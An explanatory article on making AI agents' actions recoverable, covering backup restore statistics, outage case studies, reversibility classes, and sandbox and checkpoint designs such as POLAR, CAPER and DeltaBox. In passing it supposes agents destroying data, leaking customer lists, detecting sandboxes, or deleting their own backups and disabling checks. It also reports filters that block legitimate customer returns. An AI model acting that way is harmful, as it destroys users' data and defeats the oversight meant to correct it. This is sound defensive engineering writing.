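A firm that tests its backups once a month for a year without a failure can claim, with 95 percent confidence, only that at least 78 percent of restores will succeed. After a single successful test, it can claim only 5 percent.

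A test plan that allows one failed restore needs 93 tests to support a 95 percent success rate. In practice, the team will fix the cause of the failure, and the new procedure will then need its own run of successful tests.

These tests also cover only part of δ. In the earlier example with `prices.csv`, the owner multiplied a 97 percent chance of noticing the error in time by a 98 percent chance that the restore then works. Supporting the 98 percent figure would take 149 successful restore tests. Restore tests can't support the 97 percent figure, however many are run, because every test begins with someone who already knows that the data needs restoring.

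### Why real accidents are harder

The formula requires independent tests, and *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) defines a success run as a series of independent tests without failure. If an administrator restores the same file 59 times in an afternoon, every attempt uses the same script and encryption key, so the later attempts add little to the first. Weekly tests vary more, but they still share a provider and a procedure, and 59 of them take over a year, during which the database grows and staff leave.

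A real accident can differ from all the tests. Atlassian (2022), which makes Jira and other software for teams, describes such an accident in its review of an outage that April. A maintenance script meant to remove an old app from customers' sites received the sites' identifiers instead of the app's and deleted 883 whole sites in 23 minutes. The company regularly tested its backups and had restored single sites before, but it had no procedure for restoring hundreds at once.

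Atlassian also couldn't return its databases to an earlier time, because other customers were still working in them. Engineers had to extract each deleted site's data from the backups and put it back among the current data. Their first method had about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks to restore every site. A second method reused the sites' old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps, and the last customers waited up to 14 days for their sites. The company met its target for data loss, with at most five minutes of work missing, but missed its target for recovery time. The script had also deleted customers' contact details, and the support form rejected anyone without a valid site address, so many customers couldn't report the problem in the usual way.

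Practicing restores still helps. Before Gmail lost a significant amount of data in 2011, Google had simulated such a loss many times, and its engineers restored all the accounts within several hours of their first estimate. A year later, a faulty deletion program removed about 600,000 audio tracks from Google Music. The company had held its annual recovery exercise weeks before, so the staff knew that loading backup tapes by hand was much faster than using the robots. They estimated that the first restore would take two days, but it took five, partly because a contractor had left out 1,862 tapes and 17 others were faulty. About 161,000 tracks weren't on tape because the program had deleted them before their first backup.

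An owner can make the tests more realistic by varying who runs the restore, what time they restore to and which copy they use. It also helps to rehearse the accident by running the destructive command with the agent's credentials on a disposable copy of the system, then trying to recover. The resulting δ applies to the conditions tested, and a claim that quotes it should include the date of the last successful test.

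### What users report about undo in agent systems

Many harnesses have their own recovery features, such as an undo command. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence of how well these features work in 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-running agents, and 12 research systems. The search found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in real work, none involving a research system. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other 10.

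Features that restore an earlier state had the worst record. Resuming from a checkpoint (a saved state of the agent's session) led to a full recovery in one report out of 27, with 13 partial recoveries and 13 failures. Some users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before the session would resume, and others recovered the session without its settings. Rollback fully recovered the run in one report out of 15. Logs did better, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no failures, because they helped people work out what had happened and repair the damage.

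These figures are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks. As with the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, nobody counted the attempts that went well. The dataset also has one entry for each combination of system and feature, so a harness whose undo command works thousands of times a day counts as much as one that hardly anybody uses. Two language models independently classified the evidence, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, without a second human reviewer.

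The reports are more useful as a list of things to test. A user of Aider, a coding agent, ran `/undo` to reverse a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another agent, found that its revert function undid the main agent's edits but not its sub-agents' edits. According to Hapuarachchi, both functions worked as designed.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort an agent's tool calls in advance by what it would take to undo them. Their classifier is a program that assigns each call to one of five classes:

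| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example from their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Act | Read the changes staged in Git |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back | Act, then notify | Make a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Create a database table |
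| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Unstage changes in Git |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without a person's authorization | Run an SQL command that writes |

The most serious effect determines the class, and any call the classifier doesn't recognize counts as R4. R1 has the three requirements for exact restoration described earlier: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A change can meet one requirement without meeting the others. For example, an audit log may record every old value while the agent has no right to write them back.

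The classes describe what the agent can undo with its existing authority, so a call's class alone doesn't determine the result of the recoverability test. An administrator may be able to restore the state left by an R3 call, and that state then counts as recoverable for the administrator.

Assigning the classes takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. Of the 31 tools drafted as restorable, one kept that label and 30 moved to a more serious class. The review can't settle which labels are right, because Sufi is one of the paper's authors and saw the AI's suggestions as he worked. But it suggests that a tool's description is a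 poor basis for promising that its effects can be undone.

A deployment can move a call to R1 by capturing the old state first. The capture contract requires the declaration about the copy described earlier, and it also requires the harness to confirm the capture before making the call and record a reference to it. If the capture fails, the call returns to its original class. A saved copy of a file covers only that file, not a payment, a change of access rights or a message that the same call triggers. The classifier checks that the declaration and confirmation exist, but it doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete.

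The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to compare a guard that becomes stricter once the agent has read data with a simpler read/write rule. The guard would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to an action, while the rule would have paused it in 18. The guard would also have made nine more approval requests than the rule in 1,209 harmless runs. It caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated web retrieval as a way for data to leak, and the replay didn't test how the agents or users would have responded to a pause.

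### Three ways to undo an edit

In their file experiment, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to reverse an agent's edit when somebody else may have changed the file since. Suppose a shop's information page has two paragraphs. The agent introduces an error in the first, and a colleague later improves the second:

| Version | First paragraph | Second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Captured before the edit | Delivery takes 5 days. | Returns are free. |
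| After the agent's edit | Delivery takes 50 days. | Returns are free. |
| After the colleague's edit | Delivery takes 50 days. | Returns are free for 30 days. |

A whole-file restore puts back the captured version, which corrects the delivery time but erases the colleague's 30-day limit. An unchanged-only restore first checks whether the file is still as the agent left it. Here it isn't, so the program changes nothing and leaves the decision to a person.

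A three-way merge compares the agent's version with the captured one to find what the agent changed, and with the current one to find what others have changed since. It then reverses the agent's edit and keeps the others' changes, which gives "5 days" and "free for 30 days". If the colleague had instead rewritten the delivery sentence as "50 working days", the two changes would overlap and the merge would leave the conflict unresolved.

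The researchers tried each method on four small text files, which differed in their characters and line endings:

| Situation | Whole-file restore | Unchanged-only restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Defers | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Later edit on the same line | Erases the later edit | Defers | Defers |
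| No capture available | Harness withholds the agent's edit | Harness withholds the agent's edit | Harness withholds the agent's edit |

All four files gave the same result in every cell, which shows that the methods behave consistently. But four variants of one small text can't show how often a merge succeeds on real documents.

The three-way merge did best here, although it compares only text. If a colleague had used a wrong price in one paragraph to calculate a total in another, the merge would correct the price and keep the wrong total. Unchanged-only restore avoids this, but it leaves the error in place until somebody decides what to do, and that delay counts towards the deadline. For a file that only the agent has touched, all three give the same result, so the unchanged-only method is a sensible default. A merge is worth adding for text that several people edit, provided somebody reads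 the result.

### Later work in Git and SQLite

The second experiment used six tools for Git and SQLite, in 16 scenarios with two sets of text each. Several undo commands worked only if nothing else had happened between the action and the undo. For example, a soft reset moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files alone. It restored the earlier state after an ordinary commit by the agent. But if a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk.

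Undoing a change to the staging area had a similar weakness. If a user had staged one version of a file and then kept editing, unstaging and restaging the file staged the newer text instead of the version the user had chosen.

The SQL tool committed every write before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi reversed these writes with a condition instead. If the agent had changed the price of product 7 from 5 to 50, for example, a command of this kind would be:

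```
UPDATE prices SET price = 5 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 50
```

In the tests, the conditional command restored the old value and preserved a later edit to another row. If someone had since changed the same row, the condition matched nothing and the newer value stayed. But if a colleague changed the price to 6 and then deliberately back to 50, the command would overwrite that decision. Checking a version number that increases with every change would prevent this.

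Six of the scenarios involved later work by a colleague, and four of them show how much the outcomes can differ:

| Attempted recovery | Mistake removed? | Earlier state restored exactly? | Later work kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the agent's table, to which a colleague has added a row | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drop that table only if nobody has changed it | No, it defers | No | Yes |
| Soft reset after a colleague's commit | No | No | Not on the branch |
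| Reverse the agent's update after a colleague has changed another row | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first row, the database matched its earlier state exactly, but the colleague's work was gone. The last row shows the outcome an owner would want, but the database did not match its earlier state because it still contained the colleague's change. A test that checks only for an exact match would therefore accept the destructive restore and reject the good one.

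When people keep working after the error, the target in the definition of a recoverable state should be the home state plus all legitimate later changes. Nobody has a copy of that version to compare with, so the person restoring the data has to check separately that the mistake is gone and that the later changes are still there.

### Restoring only what the agent damaged

Suppose the shop notices at 15:00 on Wednesday that the agent deleted 9,000 orders at 10:14:05, and customers have placed 120 new orders since the deletion. Returning the live database to 10:14:04 would recover the 9,000 orders but lose the 120. The administrator should first save a copy of the damaged live database, because it contains the only record of those 120 orders. She can then rebuild the earlier database on a spare server and copy the missing orders from there into the live database.

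She shouldn't copy all 9,000, because they include the test orders that the user wanted to delete. She also has to leave out any order that someone had a good reason to remove after 10:14, such as one from a customer who asked the shop to erase their data. Other tables may need repair too. If a nightly job has already calculated sales totals without the missing orders, somebody has to run it again.

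When a full return to an earlier state is unavoidable, new records can reuse old identifiers. A restored database resumes numbering from where it was when the copy was made, so a new customer could get the number of one whose record was lost. GitLab raised all its counters by 100,000 before reopening, which kept old numbers in emails and links from pointing to new records.

Recovery takes more work the later the damage is discovered. Google warns that late recovery usually means merging old data with the current state, which makes the restore much more complicated. The application may also have changed, so that old rows no longer fit the current tables. Neither problem arises in a restore test that starts from an idle database and ends with an exact copy. To test a late recovery, the administrator can delete some rows from a disposable copy, add new orders, and then try to recover the deleted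 rows without losing the new orders.

### What the experiments left out

In every trial by Waghmare and Sufi, the later edit was complete before the recovery began, so they didn't test simultaneous writers. A colleague may save a new version of a file after a program checks that the file is unchanged but before it writes the old version back. The program then overwrites her work even though the check passed. The conditional `UPDATE` largely avoids this problem because the database checks and writes in one operation. For ordinary files, the administrator should stop other people and programs from writing until the restore is complete.

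They also left out crashes during a restore, file metadata such as permissions and dates, and copies that expire before anyone needs them. They did not test what happens if the agent loses its access rights between the capture and the restore, which may well happen after a serious mistake. Any of these can leave the agent unable to undo an action that is still labeled R1.

A further experiment found that even closing a browser tab can be restorable in one setup and not in another. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab brought back unsaved text in a plain text box, but in Safari the box was empty. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the browsers ran under different conditions, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Anyone who wants to treat closing a tab as restorable in a deployment has to test it with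 that deployment's browser and editor.

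## Keeping the agent among recoverable states

Restore tests take place before an agent starts work. During a session, the harness has to decide within seconds whether to run each tool call. If it runs only calls whose possible results are all recoverable, the agent stays in the safe set.

### One decision, step by step

The harness can decide in six steps. They combine rules from the earlier sections, and there is no published test of the whole procedure.

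1. Predict which data and copies the call could change, including through scripts, triggers and linked tables.
2. For each possible result, look for a copy that the named party could restore from, and check that it is recent enough and will last long enough.
3. If there is no such copy, capture what a restore would need.
4. Open the new copy, confirm that it is complete, and repeat the check in step 2.
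5. Run the call if every predicted result passes.
6. Otherwise, ask someone with the authority to accept the loss. Refuse if the owner has ruled out such a loss or nobody is available to answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the shop's orders from before 2020. At 10:00 the agent proposes `UPDATE orders SET status = 'archived'`. The statement has no date condition, so it would overwrite the status of all 40,000 orders. This version of the shop has no log archive, only a midnight dump that the system keeps for 168 hours. Staff review the orders once a week, and the owner will accept losing one hour of status changes.

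The dump fails step 2, so the harness saves the old statuses first. It runs these commands from its own account, so that the agent has no right to drop the saved table:

```
BEGIN;
LOCK TABLE orders IN SHARE ROW EXCLUSIVE MODE;
CREATE TABLE undo.orders_status AS SELECT id, status FROM orders;
-- confirm that the saved table has 40,000 rows
UPDATE orders SET status = 'archived';
COMMIT;
```

The lock stops anyone from changing an order between the capture and the update. With a as the age of the copy, D as the detection delay and L as the time a restore needs, the two cases compare as follows:

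| Check | Midnight dump only | With the saved statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Status changes a restore would lose | Up to 10 hours' worth | None from before the update |
| Retention needed, a + D + L | 10 + 168 + 4 = 182 hours | 0 + 168 + 1 = 169 hours |
| Retention available | 168 hours | 336 hours |
| Decision | Ask | Act |

To undo the update, the administrator copies the old statuses back under a condition that spares any order whose status has changed again since.

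The procedure allows a wrong command here because it checks only whether someone can undo the update. The user wanted to archive old orders, but the agent archived every order. The row count from step 1 is still a good reason to ask the user first, since 40,000 rows is the whole table.

### Reversible actions in planning

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, has a formal version of step 2. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state s as a set of true facts. An action a deletes some facts and adds others, so its result is

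a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if a single sequence of actions π, the reverse plan, gives π[a[s]] = s for every s in S where the agent can take a.

The choice of S can change the answer. Suppose a bin holds only one file of each name. Moving `notes.txt` there deletes the fact "in the folder" and adds "in the bin", and restoring it does the opposite. If the bin was empty, restoring the file returns everything to its original state. If the bin already held an older `notes.txt`, the move replaces it, and the restore leaves the bin empty. The move produces the same state in both cases, so no single plan can return to both starting states.

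The `UPDATE` has this problem on a larger scale, because every possible combination of old statuses leads to the same 40,000 archived orders. Saving the old statuses in a table first solves it, because each combination then leaves a different saved table.

Some actions have several possible outcomes. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, distinguish weak reversal, where some route back exists from each outcome, from strong reversal, where a policy guarantees the return. They also give each a cost:

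- The weak cost is the cheapest route back from the least favourable outcome.
- The strong cost is the most expensive route that the policy could take.

In one example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to the cart at a guaranteed cost of 1. If the agent has ordered the item and it has shipped, returning it costs 10, and finding it again and putting it back in the cart cost 1 each. The weak cost is therefore 12, which assumes the item stays in stock. But the item may sell out before it reaches the cart, and the agent then has to search again. Because this can happen any number of times, the strong cost has no upper limit.

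Canonaco and colleagues suggest that a human may need to approve actions that lack an acceptable strong bound. That fits step 6, because a restore that might need endless retries isn't guaranteed to meet a deadline. Their model contains no probabilities, so an owner still needs δ for restores that usually work but sometimes fail.

### POLAR's search for an inverse

*POLAR* applies this idea to tool calls. An expert first writes a catalogue that describes how each tool's changes can be undone. The expert gives each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 to show their confidence in it.

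| What the catalogue records about the tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up irreversibly | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The program works backwards through the proposed calls and looks up an inverse for each one. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses any sequence below 0.80. An entry for compensation with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855, so it passes. Of 979 plans the program approved, about a third relied on compensation, which the recoverability test doesn't count.

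The planning definition requires applying the reverse plan to the state after the action and comparing the result with the original state. *POLAR* checks its conditions against the state before the action, without simulating the complete state afterwards or running the inverse. Suppose an agent transfers a document to a colleague's account, and the catalogue lists transferring it back as the inverse. The condition holds because the agent owns the document before the transfer, but afterwards the agent no longer has the right to take it back.

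The researchers tested the filter with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with 150 attempted runs for each pairing of model and company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 pairings. For the airline, four of the models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that scored highest without the filter lost 0.07 and 0.12. Retail scores mostly fell, by as much as 0.24. In the retail runs, the filter often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to.

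A further trial casts doubt on the value of the search. The researchers limited the catalogue to exact inverses, of which the airline had none, so the filter refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue. The gain may therefore come from refusing more often. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the filter prevented.

### CoAgent's prepared inverse

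*CoAgent* requires a working inverse before a tool can change anything. It is a layer between agents and the system they share, designed for several agents working at once. It gives the agents a fixed order at launch. If one agent's change arrives too late for its place in that order, the layer undoes the later changes, applies the late one and redoes the others. Each tool that writes therefore has three parts:

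1. **Prepare** runs just before the change and saves everything the inverse will need in a temporary directory.
2. **Execute** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state and can run at any time.

For a command that drops a database, the first part saves the table definitions and all the rows. For the shop's `UPDATE`, it would save the order numbers and statuses.

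The layer undoes changes from newest to oldest. If one agent changes a price from 5 to 6 and another then changes it to 7, the inverses restore 6 and then 5. Running the inverses in the opposite order would leave the price at 6. When a tool has no inverse, the layer holds calls to it until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

In the main test, pairs of agents worked on ten combinations of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials each. They finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after the other, used about 15 percent more tokens (the units of text that models process), and got about 5 percent fewer trials right. Without coordination, agents got only 13 percent of trials right.

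In a second test, a separate agent wrote 25 tools for 71 fault-finding and repair tasks on a server cluster. All 12 tools that made changes had an executable inverse. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, against 45 for an agent with an unrestricted shell. The researchers attribute the gap to the tool list, which gave the agents clues about what to check. Neither experiment measured how well the inverses recover data after an agent's own mistake.

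The method depends on a complete list of what each tool affects. One change to a cluster can set off others, and if the list omits them, the inverse may not undo them. The layer also empties the temporary directory when the agent's session commits. If it handled the shop's `UPDATE` this way, the old statuses would be gone before the weekly review.

### Copying the workspace before each command

A harness that copies the whole workspace doesn't need an inverse for every tool. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly and blocks destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`. Before any other command, such as `pip install`, the sandbox copies the workspace. It then checks the command's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which is conventionally zero for success. The sandbox restores the copy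 if the code isn't zero and deletes the copy if it is.

This protects against commands that fail partway through, but the `UPDATE` on 40,000 orders and a script that replaces `notes.txt` with a summary would both return zero. In both cases, the sandbox would treat the mistake as a success and discard what it needs to undo the change.

The sandbox behaved as intended in all 20 attempts in each of four categories: harmless commands, forbidden commands, failed changes and valid changes. By the calculation used for restore tests, 20 successes show only that reliability is at least 86 percent for each category, at 95 percent confidence, if the attempts were independent.

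Yan reports an overhead of 14.5 percent. But the published times for installing a package are 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, and

(6.51 − 4.69) / 4.69 = 0.39

so the overhead in this test was about 39 percent. The 1.82 seconds are more useful for planning, because they went mostly on copying a 250 MB workspace. At the same speed, a 25 GB folder would add about three minutes to every command.

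Filesystems that share unchanged blocks between copies avoid most of this overhead. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) cloned 1,000 files, 78 MB in all, in 6.3 milliseconds on Apple's filesystem, and the same number of files in 15.6 milliseconds on Btrfs. Each agent works freely in its own clone, and a person approves the changes before the agent commits them to the real folder, much as with YoloFS. In an evaluation on logs of 52 real coding sessions, this reduced approval requests from 53 percent of tool calls to about 1 percent, but the person then has to judge many changes at once.

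### CAPER's trial run

The text of a command may not reveal its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes only build files in one project but source code and `.git` in another. Their system, CAPER, runs a command first and then decides whether to keep the result:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
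2. It runs the command there, records the command's requests to the operating system, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 KiB, which covers changed files, attempted connections, reads of passwords or keys, and output.
4. A second language model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If that model approves, the container keeps its new state. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

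On 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER, 6.7 percent of runs with CAPER ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent for six other systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which a routine tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each with a harmless twin that uses the same command. On these tasks they varied what the approving model could see:

| Evidence besides the conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
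|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the changed text | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Prediction prevented harm at least as well as observation, but with predictions the approving model still blocked most harmless commands. An owner would probably switch off such a filter within a day. For step 1 of the decision procedure, a trial run is therefore better than a prediction wherever a disposable copy of the system is available. A trial run doesn't replace good judgment, however. When a weaker approving model was given observed effects, the share of harmless twins it blocked fell from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent.

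In one task, `make migrate` also dropped three tables from a database file. The report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 KB, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The shop's `UPDATE` would be harder to catch, because overwriting statuses may not shrink the file, and the report includes changed content only for small text files. If the database is on another server, the command can't reach it from the container, so the report can't show how the command would change it.

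CAPER adds about 0.5 seconds to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the approving model typically takes another 3.2 seconds. After approval, CAPER discards the snapshot. If the approving model was wrong, the owner has to rely on other copies.

### Restoring programs along with files

Programs keep data in memory, so a running program can still hold the old data after a file is restored. Suppose an editor has loaded a `prices.csv` with wrong prices, and the harness restores the correct file. The next time the editor saves, it writes the wrong prices back. Restarting the editor avoids this but loses whatever else it had in memory.

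*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves and restores files and memory together. At each checkpoint, the sandbox freezes the current layer of file changes and starts a new layer on top. It also makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. To go back, the sandbox switches to the old file layers and continues from a copy of the frozen process.

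They compared it with two products that save whole virtual machines, using recorded coding sessions:

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for its language model, so the agent loses no time. If the sandbox has already removed the frozen process to free memory, it restores the state from an image on disk in 9.3 milliseconds, compared with 14.2 seconds for copying the files back and rerunning all the earlier commands.

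Saving is fast because the changes are small. An average step changed 12.2 percent of the process's memory and about 0.005 percent of the stored files. A command that rewrites a large database would presumably take longer to save. The sandbox restores only the agent's process and one project folder, so changes to files elsewhere or to a remote database remain.

### What each design needs and misses

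| Design | What someone must know beforehand | Measured cost | Program memory | Network effects | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | The inverse of every tool | No extra model calls | Not restored | Refuses the calls its catalogue lists | It makes no copy |
| CoAgent | What each tool affects, and its inverse | About 15% more tokens | Only what the inverse covers | Delays tools without an inverse | Until the session commits |
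| Transactional sandbox | Which commands are harmless or forbidden | 1.8 s for 250 MB | Not restored | Not undone | Until the command succeeds |
| CAPER | The user's task | 0.5 s, plus 3.2 s for approval | Not restored | Blocked by the container | Until approval |
| DeltaBox | Which folder and processes to cover | 1.9 ms per restore | Restored | Not undone | Until a clean-up |

These overheads come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. None of the designs can undo an email or payment that has already left the system.

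Most designs that save data to reverse a change during the session delete it once they accept the change, which is a problem when an error is found days later. Such a harness should move the saved data to longer-lasting storage before the clean-up. For files, it is reasonable to combine a trial run with a later snapshot, kept for as long as an error may take to be found. For a live database, saving the old values is more practical, because the harness can seldom run the command on a disposable copy of the whole server.

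### How the procedure fails

The agent may predict the effects of a change incorrectly. For example, it may expect an `UPDATE` to change one column when a trigger also recalculates the customers' discounts. The harness can detect this by comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones before it commits. A row count alone won't reveal the discount changes, because they are in another table. A trial run may not reveal them either. Wu and colleagues warn that a tool may behave differently at another time or detect that it is in a sandbox, so the harness has to check the changes made in the real run too.

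**The capture is incomplete.** In the same example, the saved table has all 40,000 rows, so it passes a simple count, but it contains only order statuses and no discounts. The administrator can find the missing data by running the update and its inverse on a scratch copy of the database, with the same triggers, and comparing every table with the original, which will show that the discounts differ. This test takes too long to run before every command, but for a tool that agents use often, it is needed only when someone changes the tool or the database.

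**Many small steps can add up to an unrecoverable state.** Suppose an agent makes 300 updates, and each takes one minute to reverse. If the deadline allows four hours for a restore, each update passes on its own, but reversing all of them takes five hours. Each step also adds to the risk that an inverse fails, as in the earlier example of a file that an agent kept overwriting and restoring. One missing capture in the middle can make every earlier state unrecoverable.

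The harness can detect a gradual loss of recoverability only if it checks the route back to the start of the session as well as to the previous step. It can keep a running total of the restore time and count the copies that still contain the starting state. When either gets close to its limit, the harness should make a new full copy or stop the agent. With a full copy from the start of the session, the harness also doesn't have to undo the agent's changes one by one.

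**The captured data disappears too soon.** A clean-up job may delete the saved statuses before the weekly review, or another agent may drop the table because nothing seems to use it. When copies store only changes, a recent copy may also be unreadable without an older one. Dong and colleagues therefore keep an index of these dependencies, and their sandbox deletes an image only when no state the agent might still return to depends on it.

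Losing a copy causes no error until someone needs it, so a scheduled program has to check that the copy still exists. For the shop, the program could open the saved table every night, confirm that it still has 40,000 rows, and alert the administrator if it is missing or due to expire before the review. The program should run under an account that the agent can't use, because otherwise the agent could delete the copy and also switch off the check.

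## Harms that a restore does not undo

Even if every safeguard so far works and the administrator can restore whatever the agent changes, the agent can still harm people, because a restore changes only stored data. The agent can also do wrong by keeping data recoverable, since some records should be permanently deleted.

### Is recoverability enough, and is it needed?

The shop's agent could cause any of these four incidents:

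| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | It moves old drafts to another folder, and the owner moves them back | It puts the customer list on the public website for an hour, then takes it down |
| Unrecoverable | It erases every copy of a printer's error log from 2019 | It erases `notes.txt`, the only copy of a year's research |

Once the customer list is offline again, every file is exactly as it was, so the state passes the recoverability test. But strangers may still have the list, so a state that passes can still be unsafe. A state can also be safe without passing, as with the printer log, which nobody will want back. Some tasks require irreversible steps. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* includes experiments on a version of Sokoban in which coins disappear when the agent collects them, so an agent that avoided every irreversible move could never finish.

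The recoverability test misses harms such as publishing a customer list, because restoring the files and database does not make outsiders forget what they read. The test could catch these harms if the state included what outsiders know, but it would then also forbid most work that involves other people, such as sending a newsletter that the owner asked for.

The printer log is easier to deal with because the owner can leave it out of the home state, and then losing it no longer counts. Someone has to say which data doesn't matter, but that takes less foresight than listing every possible harm, and anything the owner forgets to exclude stays protected. Recoverability is therefore a sensible default condition for data the owner hasn't agreed to lose. Other rules have to limit what the agent may reveal, send and spend. Waghmare and Sufi likewise present their classes as an addition to severity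 limits and authorisation, because an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

### After a perfect restore

Suppose at 09:00 the agent changes the price of a coffee machine from $300 to $30 and gives a supplier access to the customer list. The administrator notices at 11:00, closes the shop, and by 11:40 has restored the database to its exact state at 08:59.

| Harm | What happened | What the restore changes | What remains to do |
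|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have read data | The supplier downloaded the list | It removes the supplier's access | Ask the supplier to delete the list, and warn the customers |
| Messages and payments have gone out | 20 people paid $30 and received a confirmation | It deletes the shop's record of their orders | Deliver the machines or refund the money |
| Someone has acted on wrong data | The manager saw rapid sales and ordered 50 more machines | It corrects the sales figures | Ask the manufacturer to cancel |
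| The service was down | Nobody could buy anything for 40 minutes | Nothing | Accept the lost sales |

The restore leaves the 20 buyers worse off, because the shop has taken their money but no longer has a record of their orders. The administrator needs a list, unaffected by the restore, of outgoing payments and messages, such as the payment company's records.

Better backups don't reduce the risk of disclosure and can increase it, because the customer list could also leak from any extra copy. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, saving the old state can't lower the class of an action that discloses something. Protection has to come before the action, for example by denying the agent access to the list or blocking the agent's outgoing connections.

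Decisions based on the wrong figures are the hardest to trace. A log may show that the manager opened the sales page, but not that she phoned the manufacturer afterwards. People outside the firm may have reacted too. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026), a paper on what agents may do for their users, gives the example of a market price to which competitors have already responded. After a restore, the administrator should therefore still tell everyone who could have seen the wrong figures.

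The deadline in the definition of a recoverable state limits how long an outage may last. A restore that meets the deadline passes the test, no matter how many customers were unable to use the shop during the outage.

### When compensation helps

Compensation can reduce some of these harms, particularly if the other party has agreed in advance to a way of cancelling. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea of sagas to agents built on language models. Their system pairs each step T₁, …, Tₙ of a plan with a compensating step C₁, …, Cₙ. If step j fails, it runs the compensating steps for everything already done, newest first:

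C_{j−1}, …, C₂, C₁

Their example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there, and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the fourth booking fails (j = 4), and the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight to Berlin.

Chang and Geng describe the result of the cancellations as a return to the original state, but they also specify that cancelling the flight incurs "applicable fees". If the airline keeps $150 and the railway $20, the traveller has lost $170 and has no trip. That is much better than paying for a trip with nowhere to sleep in Cologne, but it doesn't restore the original state. The cheap fare may also be gone by the time the system tries again.

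Their experiments contained no bookings to cancel. In March 2025 they gave four language models scheduling problems, including one in which Pat has to drive two friends from an airport to a wedding by 15:00. At 13:00 an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat setting out for the airport at 13:05, although in the original plan he had already been there, and the group arrived 55 minutes late. SagaLLM avoids this kind of mistake by recording completed steps outside the model. If the record shows that Pat is 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive, the new total is

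10 + 3 × (40 − 10) = 100 minutes

Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly. But they print no SagaLLM schedule for it, and the GPT-o1 schedule they print gets everyone to the wedding in time. They also give no success rates. The examples support keeping a reliable record of what has already happened, which any compensation needs, but they don't show how well the compensation works.

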